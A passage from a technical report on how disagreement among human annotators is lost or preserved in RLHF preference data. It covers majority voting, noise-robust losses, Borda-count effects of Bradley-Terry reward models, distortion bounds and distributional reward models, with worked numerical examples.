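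Stronger evidence against carelessness comes from *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), which analysed HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts in which annotators marked the words behind their decisions. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In 43 per cent of the test posts on which they disagreed, they chose only between hate speech and offensive. When two annotators split this way, their highlighted words overlapped substantially in 73 per cent of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The highlights of annotators who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of annotators who chose the same one.

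So the dissenters had read the post. They may have had different thresholds for hatred, as Muhumuza and colleagues suggest. But an annotator who would call the same post hateful one day and offensive the next would also highlight those words. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate real differences in threshold from noise, because each post has only three labels and no annotator labeled the same post twice.

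Information about annotators also helps distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, because mistakes should not depend much on a person's background. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 per cent higher than white participants'. Some of the disagreement therefore follows stable differences between people. But agreement was also low within each group, so background explains only part of the disagreement.

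Many discussions of this subject quote a disagreement rate of 37 per cent, but they credit it to different papers. The figure matches the 63 per cent agreement between researchers and annotators on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Wu (2026) cites in *Aligning to Illusions*. If it comes from there, it measures how often annotators disagreed with the researchers, not with one another. It also does not mean that 37 per cent of people hold minority preferences. If every pair of responses divided people in the same proportion, a minority of about 24.5 per cent would lead two people to disagree 37 per cent of the time (2 × 0.245 × 0.755).

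### How decisively reward models score divided pairs

A Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided preference as a small difference in scores. To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an open 8-billion-parameter language model, using either one aggregated label per pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. On new pairs, they recorded the probability that each model assigned to the option it scored higher, which cannot fall below 0.5.

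| Test pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on aggregated labels was slightly more decisive about pairs that annotators disagreed on than about pairs they agreed on. It was most decisive where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Its average of 0.798 for these pairs is too high, because four annotators who disagree can favour one answer by at most three to one, or 0.75.

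Training on every label lowered the model's average confidence to 0.663 on divided pairs, which is plausible, but also to 0.669 on agreed pairs. The model had become less confident about both without learning which pairs divide people. When Zhang and colleagues used small score differences to identify divided pairs, both Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better than chance. A regression model trained on every label in HelpSteer2, which uses 1-to-5 scores, separated the pairs a little, with an average gap of 0.57 points on divided pairs and 0.68 on agreed ones.

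Keeping all the labels is therefore not enough if the model cannot predict disagreement from the text. Predicting disagreement is hard, and these training sets were small by commercial standards. A larger model with more labels per pair might do better.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the same pairs and allowed it to declare a tie. It named a winner in 73.8 per cent of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1 per cent of agreed ones. It did slightly better on HelpSteer2, where the figures were 57.3 and 64.6 per cent. When annotators disagreed about whether an answer that complied with a sensitive request was better than one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent. Such a judge would penalise a chatbot for following a policy of declining whenever some users would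 want it to.

### What pipelines do with dissent

Developers usually settle disagreements before training, most commonly by majority vote, which makes a divided preference more one-sided. If annotators favour short answers by 60 to 40, a panel of three will choose the short answer 65 per cent of the time, a panel of five 68 per cent, and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent. Hiring more annotators per pair normally improves a dataset, but with majority voting it also removes more of the minority preference.

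Another method is to drop contested pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement. This discards votes on both sides, but it can increase the majority's share because chance decides which divided pairs survive. If a developer keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree, 28 per cent of the pairs in the 60/40 example remain, and 77 per cent of those favour the short answer.

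A developer can also train a model, find the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability, and flip them. If the model has learned that short answers usually win, the flipped labels will be mostly votes for long ones. Flipping all of those votes would turn a 60 to 40 split into 100 to 0. This goes further than deletion, because each person who chose the long answer is now counted as choosing the short one.

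Noise-robust losses leave the labels alone and change the formula that connects them to scores. Suppose a fraction ε of labels are the reverse of what the annotator preferred, and s is the true probability of preferring the short answer. Then

P(label says short) = (1 − ε) · s + ε · (1 − s)

The developer chooses ε, the assumed share of labels that are errors, and training finds the scores that fit. Suppose the labels favour short answers by 60 to 40. The estimated preference for short answers, s, is then 0.6 if ε is zero, 0.67 if ε is 0.2, 0.75 if ε is 0.3, and 1, a unanimous preference, if ε is 0.4. All four fit the labels perfectly. An ε of 0.4 is correct if people share one preference but pick at random in eight comparisons out of ten, since half their random picks go the wrong way. An ε of zero is correct if people are divided into firm camps or are ambivalent. Wu points out that these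 methods assume a pattern of errors that a developer can identify, which is not possible with one label per person.

All four methods, and sharpening the model's output later, move the results towards what people want if the minority labels are mistakes, but remove real preferences if they aren't. Standard accuracy checks may not reveal the difference. When Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10 per cent of HH-RLHF's training pairs, the reward models' accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who had wrongly flipped a tenth of the labels might well not notice.

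Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement between annotators when training language models. About three people rated the toxicity of each of 1,761 answers on a five-point scale. The researchers turned the ratings into training data in each of the five ways and used each version to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

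| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Toxicity fell 53 per cent more when every rating was kept than when majority voting was used, and about six times as much as when only unanimous items were kept. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

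Differences in the amount of data explain some of this. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the answers, so the unanimous set was only about a seventh the size of the majority set, while the set with every rating was about three times the size of the majority set. It is fairer to compare averaging, majority voting and using one random rater's score, since each gives one rating per answer. Averaging clearly did better than the other two. It discards who dissented and keeps only the dissent's effect on the mean, but it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so individual dissenting labels may have added little.

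Majority voting did barely better than picking one rater at random, possibly because of the rating scale. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and the tie-break then picks one at random. Majority voting might do better with more raters or with only two options.

The experiment's main limitation is that it measured toxicity, not whether the model reflected the views of all the people who gave the ratings. A participant who saw nothing toxic in an answer gains nothing from a model that avoids such answers. The experiment also covered only prompts about gender, and two human experts checked the automated scores on just 50 answers, agreeing with them about 85 per cent of the time.

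Muhumuza and colleagues found that preserving disagreement between annotators in the HateXplain dataset did not improve accuracy. A classifier trained on majority labels was right about 80 per cent of unanimous test posts and 58 per cent of contested ones. Training on the proportions of votes gave almost identical figures. A model that averaged separate outputs for each of 106 annotators was right about 55 per cent of contested posts. The researchers scored all three models against the majority label, which an annotator picked at random from the panel would match only 67 per cent of the time on a post that splits two to one. They nevertheless present the results as a failure to recover what majority voting had discarded. Preserving disagreement did lower the models' confidence when they were wrong. Average confidence in errors on the border between hateful and offensive fell from 0.71 with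 majority labels to 0.65 with vote proportions and 0.50 with separate outputs.

### Answers that are not preferences

Some researchers think efforts to preserve disagreement have overlooked the more basic problem that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers, which he called non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data also contain non-attitudes, and that developers should find out which labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

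Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which one person had scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

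These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. The list of ten causes has the same weakness, but the results were opposite. Zhang and colleagues read the answers and found reasons for disagreement, while Ghafouri and colleagues often found none. The examples suggest that both can be right about different content, since few people have firm views on a greeting but many do on how long an explanation should be.

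In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The dataset contains three pairs of prompts that mean the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

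In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing ordinary noise around a shared opinion should not shift the average this way. A developer who keeps every label may therefore end up with a more permissive safety standard because of answers that reflect no considered view.

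But the result does not establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is consistent, while someone who places most prompts in the middle has room to vary in both directions. Inconsistency fell sharply as average harm rating rose (a correlation of −0.65), and the scale's fixed endpoints might account for part of this. In that case, the filter would remove people with moderate or permissive views as well as people with no views, and would itself suppress a minority preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably does not single out a social group, though it could still single out an opinion. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

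Inattention is a simpler explanation, but the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. An experiment by Wu supports the same conclusion. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, the participant praised its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

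People who defend an answer they rejected minutes earlier cannot have cared much about the difference, but they may still have had a preference. Two unfamiliar paragraphs on one subject are easy to confuse in memory, and some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice even while the screen showed the answer they had rejected. The finding casts more doubt on written justifications as proof of a preference than on the choices themselves.

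A forced choice can also create disagreement among people who would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. One of their examples is the date of the country's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined other territories to form Malaysia. For 79 per cent of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so a system that keeps only one answer would discard others that most judges accepted.

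The finding that about 80 per cent of prompts had two or more majority-approved answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants approved 65 per cent of the answers they saw, and if each of them had approved answers at random at that rate, the result would have been almost exactly the same. The case for several valid answers therefore depends on the reasons participants wrote down. Still, the design has the advantage that people who accept both answers can say so, whereas a forced choice would record them as disagreeing.

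### Collecting labels that separate the cases

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items, rewording others, and varying the order in which answers appear. Developers would then use the results to exclude or downweight non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce unstable answers, and keep stable disagreement as a preference. They accept that a constructed preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model can learn as such. Such a preference is close to ambivalence, and a rule that excluded anyone whose answers changed would remove it along with the non-attitudes.

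These checks cost money, but publishing labels that developers already have costs little. Xu and colleagues urge dataset creators to release each annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's creators now do, and to record relevant facts about the annotators. A developer could still train on the majority label, and others could later check whether the same people dissented each time.

Even repeated labels linked to individual annotators would not show whether annotators have different preferences or just read the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may label consistently, and they would look like two firm camps. Yet they might agree completely if the question were clearer. To tell the difference, developers would have to interview annotators about how they read the instructions, or test statistically whether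 the same question works differently in different groups.

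## Fitting one reward function to people who want different things

Fitting one reward function to everyone's choices loses information even if the developer keeps every label and every label records a real preference. How much this loss matters depends on how many answers people compare and how strongly they feel about them.

### One pair of answers

Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a pair that people split 60 to 40, this gives the more popular option the lead of 0.41 calculated earlier, whether the choices came from people with firm, opposing preferences or from ambivalent people. Pooling choices on a single pair therefore doesn't by itself exaggerate the majority's preference, although the trained reward models in the previous section were often too decisive about divided pairs.

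The lead does hide who wants which answer, and how much they care. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 2 units and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 4, where a unit is one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Members of the majority then choose A 88.1 per cent of the time and members of the minority 1.8 per cent of the time. The pooled share for A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

so the fitted model puts A ahead by 0.14. Average utility favours B, because A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

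A much stronger minority preference would not change the outcome. People who prefer B by 4 already choose it 98 per cent of the time, so even an unlimited preference would lower A's share only to 52.8 per cent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. The pooled model picks the majority's option however strong the minority's preference becomes.

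They also show that, if the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the pooled model weights each person's preferences by how variable her choices are. The people who are surest of what they want therefore get the least weight. The variance of a choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. On the pair above, it is 0.105 for the majority and 0.018 for the minority.

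*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the grant to afford college.

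More data of the same kind would not help. A 53.6 per cent share for A would also result if everyone preferred A by 0.14, in which case A would be better on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons alone which answer has the higher average reward, if there are at least two types of user and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward. The cause is the nonlinear relationship between preferences and choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem would disappear if the probability of choosing A rose linearly with the strength of the preference, because averaging people's choices would then also average their preferences.

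Numerical ratings avoid the logistic curve used to fit pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities recovers the average utility even when the model cannot tell people apart. But people do not always use a rating scale consistently, as the PRISM ratings showed.

The calculation also makes the strong assumption that people who choose more consistently care more. Someone may always pick the answer with British spelling but not mind much if she gets the other. A patient comparing two pieces of medical advice may care a great deal and still find it hard to tell which is better. So the example shows that pooled choices can favour the wrong answer, but consistent choices in real data don't prove a strong preference.

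### Three or more answers

With more than two answers, a single set of scores may not even preserve how people split on each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, what day it is and whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers, so their analysis covers one person's ambivalence as well as disagreement between people. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives.

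At the best fit, slightly changing any one answer's score cannot make the data more probable, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts put answers in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

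Suppose 60 per cent of people rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, and 40 per cent rank them medium, long, short. If annotators compare each pair equally often and always follow their rankings, the short answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, the medium one 70 per cent and the long one 20 per cent. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for the short answer, 1.55 for the medium one and 0 for the long one.

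| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Short preferred to medium | 60% | 42% |
| Short preferred to long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium preferred to long | 100% | 82% |

The model matches the averages but none of the individual splits, and it predicts that most people would choose medium over short when most choose short. Short is the Condorcet winner here because it beats every other answer head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to pick the Condorcet winner among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda.

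Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wants. The medium answer is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 per cent of people like the short answer least. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority. In this example, that protects the minority. Critics object that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

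Shirali and colleagues illustrate the objection with summaries. A third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. The average reward is 1.33 for long or short and 1 for medium, yet medium has the highest Borda count. But medium wins only 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative, a lead of about 0.01 points. A chatbot would drift noticeably towards medium summaries only if training greatly amplified small differences in score.

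The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. In the example with three lengths, medium comes first only if more than a fifth of the answers sampled for comparison are long. With fewer, short comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues describe a case where raising one answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the sampled model often produces paraphrases of the same long answer, those paraphrases affect the scores of everything compared with them.

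Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car as their next vehicle. They estimated the reward of each answer for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A modest change in the mix of alternatives altered the Borda winner. The two rules can therefore disagree on realistic numbers, but the survey doesn't measure how often they disagree in preference data, because respondents were describing their own plans rather than judging a chatbot's answers.

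Developers can also change the winner by replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward function. Short then beats both medium and long and comes first. Annotators could produce the same result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour short answers claimed to prefer long to medium, medium's average win rate would fall to 40 per cent and short would lead with 60 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda rule gives annotators an incentive to misreport in this way.

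All of these results assume that each answer can have any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry model would never do this.

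### How much average utility pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far a method trained on comparisons can fall short of the best single policy. They put every person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the highest possible average utility.

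Gölz and colleagues model each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring x to y is σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The number k measures how closely choices follow the utilities u. They call it β, but this report already uses β for the strength of the KL penalty. If a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers would pick the worst answer one time in a hundred, k is about 4.6.

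Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while 81 per cent get 0.1 from every answer except that one. With k at 4.6, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, and every comparison comes out at about 50 per cent. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the rest 0.08, but a developer with one comparison per person has no way to find it. For large numbers of answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using such data can guarantee a distortion below

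(k / 2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.34 when k is 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would choose, rather than one that scores each answer, and treats training as a game between two policies. The solution is a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy. Comparing answers in pairs avoids forcing preferences into a ranking, which is useful because a population's preferences can be circular even when no individual's are. If three equal groups rank answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

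The table shows how the worst-case distortion grows when k is large. Here, a KL limit caps how far the policy may move from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that this limit is equivalent to the usual penalty.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF | At least about k, at most of order k² | At least exponential in k |

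At k = 4.6, RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most about 5.5. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. If the two answers in each comparison are not sampled independently, the distortion of RLHF with a KL limit has no upper bound.

The exponential result comes from a population in which pooling favours a tiny minority. With k still at 4.6, suppose 3.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer B and nothing from A or C. The rest get 1 from C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B. Annotators nearly always compare A or B with C. B beats C 4.4 per cent of the time and A beats C 4.3 per cent of the time, so B gets a slightly higher score than A, although 71 per cent of people would choose A over B if asked directly.

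This would not matter if the chatbot could give C, the favourite of almost everyone. But suppose the reference model almost never produces C, and the KL limit prevents the chatbot from learning to. That leaves A and B, and RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B. Average utility is then 0.035, whereas A would have given 0.21, six times as much. In similar populations, this ratio grows exponentially with k.

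These figures describe the worst populations the researchers could construct. A real population may lose much less, or nothing. The exponential example also requires an extreme mismatch, in which C appears in almost every comparison but almost never in the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues did not settle how badly RLHF does when the two distributions match.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) largely answered that question. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range. When the comparisons come from the same distribution as the reference model's answers, distortion grows only in proportion to k, so RLHF is as good as the best possible method up to a constant factor. When the distributions differ, and for a representative range of KL penalties, distortion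 is roughly proportional to k times B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for an answer. Because B is a logarithm, a tenfold larger mismatch adds only about 2.3 to it. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

So disagreement between users does not by itself make RLHF's average results exponentially bad. But the proof applies only when developers collect comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train. Reusing public comparisons may create a mismatch, and so may using a reward model that somebody else trained, as the Amazon team that built Rufus-Air did. The proof also assumes that individuals choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and "up to a constant" still allows differences that would matter in a product.

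### Getting closer to the average

Another approach, from Aouad and colleagues, is to assume that people's preferences are symmetric around their average, so that any deviation is as common as its opposite. Under this assumption, the answer most people choose from a pair also has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator is fitted to score the chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. In practice, this replaces the usual loss function with one for classifying choices as right or wrong.

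With unlimited data and symmetric preferences, the estimator ranks answers by their average utility, which ordinary reward learning does not always do. Its error in estimating the direction of the average preference shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Aouad and colleagues tested it on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and the rate of disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

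The assumption excludes the small, intense minority that the method might seem designed to help. In the example of 2 units against 4, 60 per cent of people are 2.4 units above the average and 40 per cent are 3.6 units below it, so the distribution is not symmetric. The sign estimator would pick A, just as ordinary training does. It also recovers only the order of the answers, or the direction of people's average preference, so the preferred answer no longer gets a larger lead from a 90–10 split than from a 60–40 split. A developer who wants to preserve those proportions would have to estimate them separately.

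Shirali and colleagues instead collect more information about annotators. They study direct preference optimisation, which also follows the Borda count, and other direct alignment methods, which likewise need no separate reward model. With two comparisons from the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and correct the formula for it:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

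where m is the average preference for A, V is its variance between people, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which measures the curve's bend. For the population above, m is −0.4 and V is 8.64. Without the correction, the formula predicts that 40 per cent of choices will favour A, and with it 61 per cent. The true figure is 54 per cent, so the correction helps but overshoots.

An exact method needs an answer from every type of user on every pair. Shirali and colleagues give a consistent loss function, meaning one that finds the policy with the best average reward given unlimited data. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no consistent loss for direct alignment can use the rest.

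In the same example, a developer could recover the average preference from the unanimous verdicts of five-person panels. If each panel has three people from the majority and two from the minority, all choosing independently, the odds that all five choose A rather than all choosing B are e^(2+2+2−4−4), or e^−2. The logarithm divided by five is −0.4, exactly the average preference. But only about one panel in 540 is unanimous, so the developer would discard nearly all the data. Shirali and colleagues conclude that getting both consistency and efficient use of data requires separate reward models for different users, which cost more to train and store.

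### Average welfare and minority representation

Even a method that always found the best average could leave a minority with nothing. When 60 per cent of people want only short answers and 40 per cent only long ones, giving everyone short answers has a distortion of 1, the best possible score. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning picks this policy because it puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out more generally that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average across the population but not the average within any subgroup. They propose a method that also covers chosen groups.

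Maximising the average does not always favour the majority either. In the example of 2 units against 4, it would give everyone B, even though 60 per cent prefer A. Representing minorities is a different goal, which might mean keeping each answer's share of the output close to its share of people's choices, or making sure that no group does too badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) combines the two goals by maximising average welfare subject to limits on the harm to any individual or group.

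One technical argument favours using the average alone. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so they cannot show whether one type of user's rewards are all higher than another's. That does not affect which answer has the highest average reward, but it does affect which type appears worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with their choices. To maximise the reward of the worst-off type, a developer must therefore first decide how to compare reward levels between people, as Gölz and colleagues do when they put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof does not settle whether fairness justifies such an assumption.

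Halpern and colleagues give an example in which two answers have the same average utility. The first gives everybody a utility of 2, while the second gives half of people 3 and the rest 1. A developer who multiplies utilities instead of adding them would prefer the first (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). This rule is called Nash welfare and is unrelated to Nash learning. A developer cannot tell which answer ranks higher under this rule from a single comparison per person, because a population of indifferent people and one split evenly between strong opposing preferences produce the same choices. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of types. The developer can then apply whichever standard of welfare she chooses.

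## Reward models that represent disagreement

A small gap between two answers' scores can mean that people are deeply divided or that few people care which answer they get. A reward model can distinguish these cases only if it outputs more than one number per answer, such as a spread of scores or a separate score for each group. The designs below differ mainly in how much developers must know about their annotators. None of them can distinguish a minority preference from noise without extra information.

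### A spread of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, treats an answer's utility as a quantity that varies with hidden context, such as who is judging. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. The likelihood of a choice is then

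P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An even split can now come from similar means or from large spreads.

The categorical version instead gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of evenly spaced utility values. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a value drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting as half. This version can represent opposing camps, which a normal distribution would average together. If half of people give an answer a utility of 2 and the rest give it −2, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at 0, a utility nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' disagreements often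 form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around a mean. Its proposed reward model can output distributions with several peaks, and did so more often on examples where repeated human ratings disagreed more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on the HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and the model was not told which was which. To measure the effect of the missing information, the researchers calculated

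r² = Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + average of s²]

which is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The method therefore detected that the labels mixed two objectives, and a large variance on an answer shows where the objectives may conflict. It did not recover separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The r² values are also hard to interpret in isolation, because the mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.53 for mixed data and the categorical model had the same value for harmlessness data alone.

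Distributional preference learning needs only anonymous choices, which makes it easy to apply to existing datasets. But the definition of hidden context includes slips and inattention, so careless annotators increase the variance just as a real minority does. Careless annotators are also difficult to remove first. In the PluriHarms ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

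### Why choices alone do not determine the variance

If 60 per cent of people choose A over B, the formula implies that A's mean exceeds B's by about 0.25 times the combined spread, √(s_A² + s_B²). A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10 fit the data equally well. More generally, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all predicted choices unchanged.

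Stretching the whole scale would not change which answer ranks first, even if a developer ranked answers by the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. A more serious problem is that preference datasets often contain only two answers per prompt, so the percentage of people who prefer one answer has to determine both the size of its lead and how the spread divides between the two. Suppose A's mean is 0.25, B's is 0, the combined spread is 1, and a developer ranks answers by their tenth percentile, the value that a tenth of the distribution lies below. If nearly all the spread belongs to A, A's tenth percentile is about −1.03 and B's is about 0, so B ranks first. If nearly all of it belongs to B, A's is about 0.25 and B's is about −1.28, so A ranks first. The model can choose between these two divisions of the spread only by generalising from other prompts.

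Fang and colleagues add two labels, called anchors, to individual answers. One says whether the answer's utility exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. This amounts to rating each answer poor, acceptable or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

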